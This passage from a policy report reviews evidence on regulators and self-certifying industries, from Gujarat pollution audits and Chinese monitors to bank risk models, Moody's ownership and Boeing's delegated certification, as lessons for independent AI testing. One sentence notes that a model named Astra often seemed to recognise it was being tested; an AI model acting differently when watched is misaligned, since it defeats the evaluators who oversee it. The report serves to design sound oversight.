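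A regulator can ignore many known violations without being captured by industry. The Gujarat board let small violations go, which is forbearance, but in the year before the trial it also cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants in the sample. This looks more like rationing effort than protecting favored plants. But the evidence is weaker than it seems, because the estimate comes from a model that assumes the board chooses its targets to reduce pollution as much as possible. A board that spared a few well-connected plants might produce much the same averages.

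Under both explanations, better assessors would still help. The 2018 paper found that the board's information about pollution was poor even with its skilful targeting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Polluters had asked the High Court to scrap the audits, arguing in part that the board never followed them up. The court refused and, according to TaxGuru, ordered the board to put the data to "meaningful use" instead of leaving it in the archives.

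### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but it also needed the High Court's consent, which came in 2015. J-PAL, the research network to which the trial's researchers belong, presents the outcome as a success in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. New software assigns auditors to plants at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which plant.

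The experiment's funder, 3ie, reported in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the board had adopted random assignment and fixed fees but four years later still had no on-site backchecks. Officials read the audit reports themselves instead. A former official said the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. 3ie suspected a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. The researchers roughly estimated that the whole package cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but the board would have to pay for backchecks while the benefits went to the public.

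Gujarat's current system is therefore untested. Auditors can no longer lose a client by being honest, but a plant can still offer a bribe to its assigned auditor, and reviewing reports without visiting the plant won't reveal plausible made-up numbers. Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the reform but kept their old rules, under which firms certify their own compliance.

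India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require random assignment of auditors and bar those who have a financial interest in a project. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also list audits assigned by the company behind the project among an auditor's functions, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment.

### China replaces the people who ran the monitors

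China went further than Gujarat, which changed the assessor's incentives, and took local officials out of the measurement. The central government set air pollution targets and rewarded local governments for meeting them, but local governments reported their own results, according to VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020). From about 2008 to 2012, cities counted their "Blue Sky Days", on which pollution stayed under a cutoff. Slides from the finance research network ABFER, titled *Strategic Capture Of Monitors*, cite a 2014 study by Ghanem and Zhang that found reported pollution levels bunched at the cutoff. The government then built about 1,500 automated stations across 367 cities, and they began operating on different days in different places.

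*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used those dates to make 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after automation, known as regression discontinuity designs. A city's air should be much the same the day after automation as the day before, so a sudden jump in the reported figures must come from the reporting. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to breathe in, rose by 35% immediately and stayed up.

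Coincidences, such as a city automating its monitors on a smoggy day, can't explain a lasting jump across hundreds of comparisons. The American Economic Association, which published the study, notes in a summary that the estimated change was positive in more than 70% of cities, though only 33 of the increases were statistically significant on their own. Misreporting seems to have been widespread.

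Some of the jump could come from new machines reading higher than old ones, but the pattern across cities suggests that this doesn't explain all of it. Greenstone and colleagues found more underreporting in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air, where officials had more pollution to hide. A change of instrument could produce larger jumps where the air was dirtier, but it is harder to see why the size of the jump would depend on a city's income.

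Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation, which suggests that the old, biased numbers had misled the public as well as the regulator and led people to protect themselves too little.

Automation may not solve the problem permanently, because somebody still has to buy and run the equipment. In a newer study of Chinese pollution control, discussed in the ABFER slides, a reform led to new collusive ties with the monitors through procurement, and then to underreporting.

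### Bank examiners who take turns

In Gujarat and China, a better measurement showed which reports were wrong. A study of American banks had no such measurement, but it concerns the kind of judgment that AI testing often requires. State-chartered banks have both a state regulator and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. To spare them two examinations in one year, a 1994 law made the regulators of many of these banks take turns examining them every 12 or 18 months. The order follows a fixed schedule, regardless of the bank's condition.

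Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, compared the ratings that federal and state examiners gave the same banks. Both use the CAMELS scale, which covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners then raised ratings more often, partly reversing the federal downgrades. The gap appeared in every component and was widest for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

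Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners. They also began to clean up their books before federal visits. If this made them look better than usual to the tougher federal examiners, the real difference between examiners is probably larger than the difference in their ratings.

The rotation proves that the rating depends on who gives it, but the federal examiners could still have been too harsh. The evidence on that comes from what happened to the banks. Where state regulators were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government aid they received in the financial crisis. A wider gap between a particular bank's state and federal ratings also predicted that it would later get into severe trouble. These are correlations, and weak local economies could have caused some of both the leniency and the failures.

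The study had its own conflict of interest, because it found the Federal Reserve tougher than state regulators and two of its four authors worked for Federal Reserve banks. When CSBS (2012), the association of state bank supervisors, commented on an early draft, state regulators objected to the authors' affiliations and disputed some of the data. The objection about affiliations is fair, but it doesn't explain why leniency predicted later distress.

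The researchers looked for signs that state examiners were trying to get jobs at the banks, the "revolving door", and found none. The published version, *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), also reports no support for self-interest as an explanation for the regulators' leniency. State regulators were most lenient when local unemployment was high, and some also lacked staff and money. They seem to have been lenient because they cared about the local economy. An official who sincerely wants an industry to do well can be as lenient as one who hopes to work in it, and rules against gifts and job offers won't make him stricter.

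Before the 1994 law, both regulators examined these banks in every period. The researchers also found that the alternating system was significantly more lenient than having the tougher regulator examine the bank every time. Banks could influence which state regulator they got by choosing which states to enter, and those choices were related to how lenient the state regulator was.

### How much carries over to AI

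The Gujarat and Chinese studies were possible because pollution is a physical quantity with an agreed unit. A test score for an AI model stands in for something harder to measure, such as how much the model would help a novice make a weapon. The score also depends on the tester's skill, so an outsider's score is strong evidence that the developer missed something only if it is higher than the developer's. Even then, it doesn't show whether the cause was bias or lack of effort.

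AI evaluation mostly lacks fixed limits set by outsiders. Every plant faced the same dust limit and could not change it, whereas OpenAI writes its own thresholds and can change them. This makes it hard to check for bunching just below a limit. Duflo and colleagues could compare more than 13,000 audit readings with official limits, but a developer publishes a few scores per model, and limits differ between companies and change over time.

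Tests of AI models are easier to repeat than measurements of factory pollution. A plant's emissions change from day to day, so a backcheck ten days later never measures quite the same thing. An AI developer can freeze a model and let two testers put identical questions to it thousands of times, until chance has little effect on the results. For this to work, the developer must give both testers the same version with the same settings and safeguards.

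Surprise checks are harder to arrange. Banks tidied their books before a federal visit. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, so the colleges in Gujarat came unannounced. Outsiders can test a released model without warning through an ordinary account, but the model, unlike a factory chimney, may recognise a test, as Astra often seemed to.

There are also too few developers to copy the Gujarat trial directly. If testers were assigned at random to half a dozen companies, one unusual company could decide the result. Randomising within models would be more practical. Several testers could each examine many versions from different developers, with the developer sometimes choosing and paying them and a regulator sometimes doing so. A separate team would repeat a random fifth of the tests. This design would compare each tester with itself, as the most persuasive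 part of the Gujarat study did with auditors. Developers would have to give access to testers they hadn't chosen, which the Gujarat board could order its plants to do.

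## Statistical studies of shared ownership and self-reported risk

Researchers who study ownership have to use existing arrangements because nobody has randomly assigned owners to rating agencies or power plants to government ownership.

Suppose 80% of public power plants are old and 20% are new, while private plants have the opposite mix. If old plants break pollution rules 20% of the time and new ones 5% of the time, whoever owns them, then public plants will break the rules 17% of the time and private plants only 8%. The gap comes from the plants' ages rather than their ownership, a problem called selection. Comparing plants of the same age removes the gap, but researchers can only adjust for differences that somebody has measured.

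Selective recording of violations can also hide leniency. Suppose public and private plants, as groups, each commit 50 minor and 50 serious violations, and the regulator fines 10% of the minor violations it records and 50% of the serious ones. If it records every violation except 40 minor ones at public plants, it fines 30% of the recorded violations at private plants and 43% of those at public plants. Its records then make it look harsher on public plants, even though it treated them more leniently.

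The best studies limit the problem by comparing two assessors' verdicts on the same thing, or an assessor's report with what happened later.

### Moody's and its owners' other investments

Dun & Bradstreet spun off its rating agency, Moody's, in 2000 and listed it on the New York Stock Exchange. Two investment firms, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Both also held shares in many companies whose bonds Moody's rated. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2017), in *Large shareholders and credit ratings*, asked whether Moody's favoured those companies.

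The 2015 working paper *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* compares Moody's ratings of bonds with those given to the same bonds by its main competitor, Standard & Poor's (S&P). If a company is unusually safe or the economy is booming, both agencies should notice, so the difference between their ratings should stay about the same. The study covers 9,550 new bonds from 972 companies, including 927 bonds from companies that were substantial holdings of Berkshire or Davis. The researchers controlled for the company's size, debts, profits and share price volatility, for features of the bond, and for the industry and quarter.

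Relative to S&P, Moody's rated the related bonds 0.467 notches higher than it rated other bonds, where a notch is one step on a 21-point scale. That is roughly equivalent to giving nearly half of the related bonds one extra notch. S&P did not rate the related bonds unusually harshly, so the gap came from Moody's. The gap was smaller, at 0.25 notches, when measured against a third agency, Fitch.

Berkshire and Davis might simply have bought shares in the kind of company that Moody's tends to rate favorably. Moody's stock market listing helps to test this, because many of these companies issued bonds both before and after it. Before the two investors became established shareholders in Moody's, it rated bonds from companies they held only 0.085 notches higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Afterwards, the gap for the same group of companies was 0.485 notches.

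Moody's also became more generous to its clients in general after it went public, according to earlier research by Kedia and colleagues. A general loosening wouldn't produce the gap, since the comparison is with other bonds from the same quarter. But part of the gap could be due to fees if Moody's loosened most for its best-paying clients and Berkshire and Davis tended to invest in those companies. The study controls for a company's size but not for what it pays Moody's.

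Three other results are better explained by ownership than by fees. Companies held by Moody's shorter-term large shareholders got no significant advantage, though many of them must have been valuable clients too. The advantage was bigger for companies held by Berkshire, which owned more of Moody's, than for those held by Davis. Companies in which the two investors held the largest stakes had an advantage of 0.73 notches, compared with 0.42 for the rest.

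Moody's also seems to have been slower to downgrade related bonds. The researchers found 398 cases in which both agencies downgraded a bond from the same initial rating to the same lower one within a year. Relative to S&P, Moody's was about 71 days slower when the bond was related. This result is weaker than the one on new bonds, since a delay that long would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The ratings gap was also much smaller among all bonds already on the market, at about 0.1 notches.

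The study's main weakness is that the researchers couldn't check which agency was right, because none of the related new bonds defaulted within two years. Moody's may have learned something reassuring about these companies through its shareholders. If so, its higher ratings should have gone to companies with a lower estimated risk of default, and its rating changes should have moved the price of insurance against default more than usual. The researchers found neither pattern, which makes it less likely that Moody's knew more, but the tests are indirect and could have missed a real effect.

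Bonds that Moody's rated one notch above S&P paid about 0.26 percentage points less interest, so the average rating advantage saved a company roughly $400,000 a year on an average bond. The researchers found no sign that investors discounted the ratings of related companies.

The researchers also found no instruction from Berkshire or Davis to anyone at Moody's. Analysts would not have needed one, because large investors publish their holdings every quarter and an analyst could look up which companies mattered to the firm's owners. Berkshire and Davis together held a share of Moody's about half as large as Meta's share of Scale AI.

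One would expect the same pattern at S&P, which belonged to the publisher McGraw-Hill, but the 2017 article reports only weak evidence that S&P favoured the holdings of the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Goldman counted as a stable large shareholder of McGraw-Hill for only three quarters. The case therefore rests mostly on one agency and two shareholders. The evidence for those is strong, because comparisons by bond, by company and by size of stake all support the same conclusion.

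### Public bodies that break the rules

Davies and Probst report in *Regulating Government* that two-thirds of the major facilities in significant violation of the US Clean Water Act were public. This figure alone is weak evidence about the effect of ownership, because it also depends on how many of the major facilities were public and on what the facilities did.

Konisky and Teodoro made a closer comparison by choosing industries in which public and private bodies do much the same work. They used federal records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. About 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the utilities were public. They controlled for state, year, past violations, earlier enforcement or inspections, facility features such as size, and the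 surrounding county's income, unemployment and ethnic makeup.

| Outcome | Public bodies compared with private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation of the air rules | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority violation of the air rules | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations of the water rules | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations of the water rules | 29% more | Yes |
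| Fine after an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Any punitive measure after an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
| Formal enforcement after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The four violation gaps are ambiguous, because more violations could mean that public managers expect lenient treatment or that obeying the rules is harder for them. Only the three enforcement gaps measure what regulators did once they had a violation on file, which is where regulatory forbearance would show up. Of these three, only the gap in fines is statistically significant. Regulators were about as likely to take some punitive action against a public plant or hospital as against a private one, but less likely to fine it.

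The percentages also make the enforcement results look more different than they are. In the underlying estimates, public plants and hospitals were about 5 percentage points less likely to be fined, and public water utilities were about 3 points less likely to face formal action. The second gap could easily be due to chance, since a gap that large would arise 18% of the time if ownership made no difference. Konisky and Teodoro argue that it is still meaningful because their data cover nearly every facility. Such coverage removes the risk of an unrepresentative sample, but chance events can still affect the outcome of any particular case.

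The violation gaps are small in absolute terms too. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke the air rules in a given year, so a 9% increase means roughly one more violator per hundred facilities. When the researchers added every other type of large air polluter, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the variety of facilities in the larger group, which is plausible, but the finding still depends on which industries are included.

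### Higher costs or lighter penalties?

The main rival explanation is that public bodies find it harder to comply. A new filter may cost the same whoever buys it, but the manager of a public utility often has to persuade elected officials to raise water rates or taxes first. A private utility can usually pass the expense on to customers or ask its price regulator for an increase. Public hospitals and utilities may also be providers of last resort and work in harder conditions. Konisky and Teodoro include this explanation in their own theory rather than treating it as a rival. In their theory, public bodies both find it harder to comply and have less to lose by violating the rules.

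Their data can't separate the two, because both lead to more violations, but the monitoring violations offer a hint. A utility commits one when it fails to take enough water samples, analyse them properly or report the results on time. Fixing this should cost far less than fixing a contaminated water source, yet the gap between public and private utilities was twice as large for monitoring violations as for health violations. The cost of equipment therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, although a town that can't afford a filter may not be able to afford staff either. Whatever the cause, public utilities fell further behind private ones in producing the evidence that regulators need than in meeting health standards.

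Higher costs could even explain the gap in fines. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, a press release about the study, Konisky suggested that officials may sympathise with public bodies because they know how hard it is for them to raise money. That would still be forbearance, but the motive would be closer to the state bank examiners' worry about local unemployment than to a favour for a political ally. In some cases the law also limits the penalties regulators can impose on public agencies, and a regulator isn't showing forbearance when it lacks the power to fine.

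Politicians sometimes protect public enterprises from regulators. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, resisted environmental laws that stood in the way of its Tellico Dam. After it lost a series of administrative disputes and court cases, Congress exempted the dam. A regulator that expects this outcome has less reason to start a case.

Another weakness is that regulators decide what to inspect and record, so the data include only known violations. If regulators overlooked minor violations by public bodies, the true gaps in both violations and fines would be larger than the study found. But if public bodies' violations tended to be less harmful, fewer of them would deserve a fine. Konisky and Teodoro controlled for whether a facility had recently been a high-priority violator, but not for how much harm each violation did.

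### State firms in China

Pollution is a better measure than recorded violations because it doesn't depend on whom the regulator chooses to catch. *New evidence on the soft budget constraint* (Maurel and Pernet, 2020) compares how Chinese cities responded to a five-year plan, introduced in 2006, that required cuts in sulphur dioxide emissions. The plan set stricter targets for some provinces than for others, so the researchers could test whether emissions fell more where the targets were stricter.

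In cities where state firms were less important, an average target cut emissions by about 4.9%. Cities with a strong state-firm presence showed no such reduction, even though their average target was slightly larger. Average income per person was almost the same in the two groups, so poverty doesn't explain the difference.

Maurel and Pernet attribute the result to the "soft budget constraint", meaning that a state firm expects the government to cover its losses and so has less to fear from penalties. The study doesn't establish this directly, because it compares cities, and a city may have many state firms because it depends on industries that are expensive to clean up. In addition, the emissions data came from China's environmental authorities. If officials in some cities under-reported sulphur dioxide, as many did with particle pollution, part of the reported difference between cities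 could be false.

A newer Chinese study found the opposite pattern for majority state-owned firms. In *State Ownership and Corporate Compliance*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 6,211 popular phone apps in 2016 and 2017, when China was adopting its Cybersecurity Law. The law made companies responsible for security flaws in their software, with fines of up to 500,000 yuan. An outside company scanned every version of each app for the same 120 types of flaw, so the researchers could check developers' compliance without relying on the regulator to detect violations.

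They compared how the number of flaws in apps changed after June 2016, when legislators gave the law preliminary approval. The average app had about 26 flaws. Apps from firms officially registered as state-owned improved by about 2.4 flaws more than other apps, and apps from all firms with majority state ownership improved by about 1.7 more than those from purely private firms. They controlled for changes over time specific to each province, industry and type of app, and for the firm's patents, software, certificates and government contracts.

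The number of flaws fell by about 0.7 less in apps from firms with a minority state stake than in apps from private firms. Lin and colleagues conclude that a small state stake protects a firm from regulators, while a large one lets the state control it. The evidence for protection is much weaker than the evidence for control, because the 0.7 estimate is not statistically significant. The researchers also fitted a curve on which compliance is worst at about 42% state ownership, but the margin of error around that figure covers almost the whole range from 0% to 100%.

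The finding on majority ownership has limits too. Only 91 of the apps came from registered state firms. These apps also started with more flaws, so their developers may have had more easy flaws to fix, although the gap had been steady in the months before June 2016.

State control seems to be part of the explanation. Firms within three ownership layers of a government body fixed about three more flaws than private firms, while majority-state firms further removed showed no clear improvement. A manager whose career depends on political superiors has a reason to comply even if no regulator would fine the firm.

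Public ownership can therefore raise or lower compliance, probably depending on what the owner wants most. Chinese leaders had made cybersecurity a political priority, and patching an app threatened few jobs. Among apps that relied heavily on advertising, where fixing flaws could reduce revenue, state ownership made no clear difference. Cutting sulphur dioxide emissions, by contrast, can threaten a city's main employers. A state that badly wants its firms to succeed may be stricter about rules that don't slow them down.

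Lin and colleagues measured what firms did, not how regulators punished them, so their results do not contradict the finding that American regulators fined public bodies less. They cite a 2010 study by Hou and Moore that found that Chinese firms with more state ownership faced fewer penalties for financial fraud. They also describe local state-owned coal mines that got advance notice of inspections and stopped work until the inspectors had gone.

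### Banks that estimate how many borrowers will default

Since their second version, the Basel rules, the international standards for bank regulation, have let banks with approved internal models estimate the risk of their own loans. Under these rules, a bank must fund part of its lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Riskier loans require more capital. Because capital is expensive, banks generally prefer to hold less of it, so they benefit from lower risk estimates.

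The bank first estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year. It then uses a formula set by regulators to calculate how much it could lose in a year so bad that it should occur only once in a thousand years. For example, a bank might hold €100 million of corporate loans with typical terms and expect to lose 45% of the money whenever a borrower defaults. The formula requires about €9.2 million of capital if the bank estimates a 2% chance of default, but only about €7.4 million if it estimates 1%. The lower estimate reduces the required capital by €1.8 million even though the loans are the same.

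Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied Germany's introduction of this system. Banks moved to their own models in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the new and old approaches. They found that banks systematically under-reported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. An earlier version of the paper (2016) estimated that banks' predicted default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. If a bank predicted that 1% of its borrowers would default, the true figure was typically 1.5% to 2%.

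Loans made under the new approach defaulted more often and lost more money, yet they carried lower capital requirements. The banks may have made honest mistakes in their models, especially since the financial crisis began soon after Germany adopted the rules and caused defaults that few people had predicted. But a 2014 version of *The limits of model-based regulation* reports that banks charged higher interest rates on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were risky while telling the regulator that they were safe. This looks more like deliberate underreporting than unconscious bias, though the people who set interest rates may not have been the people who built the models.

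Selection is the main remaining worry. A bank had some say in which loans to move to its own models first, and could have started with those on which it expected to save the most capital. That would make the moved loans unrepresentative, but it would not explain why they defaulted more often than the bank had predicted, because the bank's forecast is compared with the outcome for the same loans.

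### Banks that estimate their own trading losses

A loan may take years to default, but a bank knows its trading losses at the end of each day. Banks report the risk of their trading as "value-at-risk". A bank that reports a daily value-at-risk of $10 million at the 99% level is predicting that it will lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in a hundred. A day with a loss above the reported value-at-risk is called an exception.

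For the period in this study, regulators multiplied the reported figure by about 3.2 to cover ten days instead of one, and then by at least 3 for safety. A bank that reported $10 million therefore needed about $95 million of capital, and one that reported $8 million for the same trades needed about $19 million less. As a check, regulators counted exceptions over the past year. If a bank had more than four, they raised the second multiplier in steps, up to a maximum of 4 for ten or more.

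Even the maximum penalty raises the capital requirement by only a third, and it comes later. A bank that is short of capital today may accept that risk, because it might be able to raise money more cheaply by then, or markets might stay calm and the error might never come to light. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested whether banks behave this way, using quarterly figures on value-at-risk and exceptions from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013.

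Counting exceptions, the days when a bank's losses exceed its reported value-at-risk, avoids one form of selection bias. Banks that are short of capital may take bigger risks, but they should then also report a higher value-at-risk, and their losses should still exceed it only one day in a hundred. Any bank with an accurate model should have about 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days, however risky its business.

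The actual average was low, at 0.54 exceptions a quarter, but it varied widely by period. Banks averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, about 1.5 during the crisis years of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. They were overcautious in calm markets and far too optimistic in the crisis, when regulators most needed accurate figures.

Begley and colleagues then compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter, which ruled out permanently poor models and market-wide shocks as explanations. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had about 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, roughly tripling the usual number. The link was stronger for banks that traded more, for banks whose share price had recently fallen, and when the whole financial system was under stress. When banks were short of capital, their reported risk also rose less in response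 to recent market turbulence, which suggests that they were choosing to assume calmer markets.

The researchers worried mainly that a crisis might damage a bank's capital and its model at the same time. A bank that failed to foresee the crisis would lose money and keep having exceptions without intending to mislead anyone. To test this, they compared banks just below and just above the limit of four exceptions a year. A bank with four has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which would bring extra scrutiny and a higher multiplier. A bank with five already faces much of that penalty, so it has less to lose by under-reporting, though its model should be hardly any worse.

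Banks just above the limit had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it, and the link with low capital was also stronger among them. This supports the idea that banks were responding to incentives but doesn't prove it. The limit is based on past exceptions, so a bank with a bad model is more likely both to cross it and to have more exceptions afterwards. With only 16 banks, few observations can lie close to the limit, so a handful of badly prepared banks could have a large effect. The sample also leaves out banks that didn't publish enough detail, and nobody knows whether those banks were more or less honest.

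The Basel system gave banks less freedom than AI developers have. Each bank estimated its own risk, but regulators wrote the formula, set the penalty and compared the estimates with actual losses. AI developers also have no daily record of losses that anyone could check their estimates against.

Regulators can also help banks look safer. In 2011 the European Banking Authority told large banks to strengthen their capital. Mosk, Ongena and colleagues found that banks substantially inflated their reported capital by reducing the deductions the rules require, without a matching increase in shareholders' equity or reduction in risk. The extent of this varied greatly between countries, which suggests that some national authorities tolerated it among their own banks. The evidence is only suggestive, because the banks also differ between countries.

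## Official inquiries into industries that certified themselves

Statistics can show that assessors controlled by the companies they assess tend to be lenient, but they rarely show what any assessor knew. Official inquiries can often find this out because they take testimony and obtain internal emails. Four such inquiries examined an aircraft maker's employees, England's water companies, the bodies that test and certify British building products, and a Japanese ministry that both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

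### Boeing staff who signed for the regulator

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing all 346 people on board. Both times, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of records to explain how the FAA came to certify it.

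The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees, then called authorized representatives, check designs on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, overseen by an FAA office with about 45 staff, including 24 engineers. Boeing employed and paid the representatives and, under a system fully in place since 2009, also appointed them. Before that, the FAA had appointed each one, and they dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The new system put Boeing managers between the representatives and the FAA. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that the earlier representatives knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would.

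The FAA also delegated more certification tasks to Boeing's representatives as the project went on, from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Some of the Boeing employees authorized to represent the FAA knew that MCAS, a flight control system on the 737 MAX, could be dangerous. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four representatives learned of this, and the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016, a representative asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly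 or received bad sensor data, as it later did in both 737 MAX crashes. Colleagues dismissed the concern, and it never reached the FAA.

Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for MAX pilots, and Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft, with options on 191 more. In 2013 Boeing staff decided to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed to this.

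Boeing could withhold the test pilot's result without anyone falsifying a report. It told the committee that the rules didn't require it to share the documents recording that result, and the committee accepted that in some cases the representatives broke no rule by staying silent.

The FAA therefore knew little about the system it was certifying. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Hours later it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The inspector general found that limitations in the FAA's own guidance and processes also led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AINonline's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). So far this is a case of weak oversight, though the committee also blamed the FAA for asking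 too few questions.

In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, MCAS could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software, and grounded it only after the second crash. This was risky but not absurd, because a fleet flies for decades, so the estimate implied a crash every few years, and the FAA expected a fix sooner than that.

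The FAA's handling of a cockpit alert is a clearer example of regulatory forbearance. The alert warns pilots when the two sensors that could trigger MCAS disagree. It was part of the approved design, so every MAX had to have a working one, but more than 80% did not. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, kept delivering the aircraft, and planned to fix the alert in 2020. The FAA confirmed in July 2019 that the alert was mandatory, but it had taken no action against Boeing when the committee reported 14 months later. The committee's leaders, DeFazio and Larsen, eventually asked the Department of Transportation's inspector general to investigate the FAA's "refusal to exercise proper oversight".

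The FAA defended delegation on grounds of cost and expertise. It can't hire enough engineers to know every aircraft as well as the manufacturer does, and other countries' authorities also delegate. The committee didn't propose ending the practice, but it wanted closer supervision and direct communication between Boeing's representatives and the agency. It was less receptive to the argument that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules, because it thought two crashes of a compliant aircraft showed that the rules were bad. The Department of Transportation's inspector general agreed in 2021 that they had followed the established process, but also found that the process didn't make Boeing's representatives independent enough.

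### Boeing gets its authority back

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft is safe and matches its approved design. The MCAS failure occurred in the approval of the design, which is a separate process.

Pressure on the representatives continued. The FAA (2020) alleged that Boeing managers had interfered with representatives in South Carolina, and Boeing later paid $1.21 million to settle that and a similar case. The Senate Commerce Committee, then led by a Republican, found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. The FAA found that, between September 2023 and February 2024, a Boeing employee pressed a representative to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet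 its delivery schedule.

The FAA proposed the maximum fine the law allowed for this and hundreds of quality violations: $3.1 million, roughly what Boeing would have owed Southwest on three aircraft. Boeing paid in 2026, but the payment became public only in September, when the FAA confirmed it to Reuters, which reported it in *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026).

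The FAA had first tried to let Boeing issue the certificates again in August 2023. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power* reports the inspector general's finding that, for the 787, the decision rested on only three inspections. The inspector general told the FAA to set "specific and measurable criteria" for Boeing to meet first, and the agency agreed to set them by September 30, 2025, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee. The FAA (2025) began returning the work on September 29. For the next several months, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) then returned all of the work to Boeing from July 20, because the two had produced "comparable production quality findings". The FAA named no criteria in either announcement.

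Alternating weeks make a fairly good test, since the same factories built the aircraft that both sets of inspectors checked. But everyone knew the schedule, and Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was deciding whether to trust them, so they had good reason to be strict. The FAA also gave no defect counts in its announcement. Even if the findings were the same, checking whether an aircraft matches its design takes less judgment than deciding whether the design is safe. As Airways points out, the decision doesn't let Boeing certify the designs.

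### Water companies that sample their own sewage

Since 2009, England's water companies have tested the treated sewage that flows continuously out of their own works and reported the results to the Environment Agency, which regulates pollution. This scheme, called operator self-monitoring, is separate from the monitoring of storm overflows, which release untreated sewage mixed with rainwater when the sewers are too full. Every storm overflow in England now has an electronic monitor that records when it discharges.

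The rules for self-monitoring include some of the protections that Gujarat lacked before its trial. According to *Monitoring and operator self-monitoring*, published by the companies' trade body, Water UK, samplers must come at random times without warning the staff who run the works, and independent laboratories must analyse the samples. The agency audits the results and makes unannounced inspections, more than twice as many in 2025 as the year before. But the laboratories can test only the samples they receive, which the company still takes itself.

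In 2019 Ofwat, the industry's economic regulator, found that Southern Water had got around these protections by manipulating sampling between 2010 and 2017. Staff found out when samplers were coming and stopped the flow from treatment works that might fail, in some cases by taking sewage away in tankers. The samplers then had nothing to collect, so the Environment Agency saw no violation, and even honest laboratories could fail to notice. Southern agreed to a package worth £126 million, nearly all of it in rebates to customers.

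The Independent Water Commission, led by the former Bank of England deputy governor Sir Jon Cunliffe, published its review of the water industry in July 2025. It recommended more automation, third-party checks and intelligence-led inspections. The BBC's *Five key takeaways from the landmark water sector review* explains that the commission partly accepted the companies' best defence, cost, and did not recommend giving all monitoring to the regulator. The government announced the same day that it would replace self-monitoring with "Open Monitoring". *To ‘cut sewage pollution in half by 2030’*, by the law firm White & Case, takes this to mean that the regulator and the public would both see the data immediately. The firm worries that campaigners would use the data to bring private prosecutions, which would deter investors.

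The companies themselves had been asking for the scheme to end. Water UK argues that the public has no faith in it, however efficient it is. A good result does little for a company if nobody believes it, so even an honest firm can gain by giving up control of its assessor.

Progress has been slow. In 2026 Water UK still described Open Monitoring as "not fully defined". Companies are installing continuous monitors in rivers above and below sewage outlets. These can't measure ammonia precisely enough to check it against a permit, and they miss many other pollutants, so someone will still have to take samples.

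### Certifiers who didn't want to lose customers

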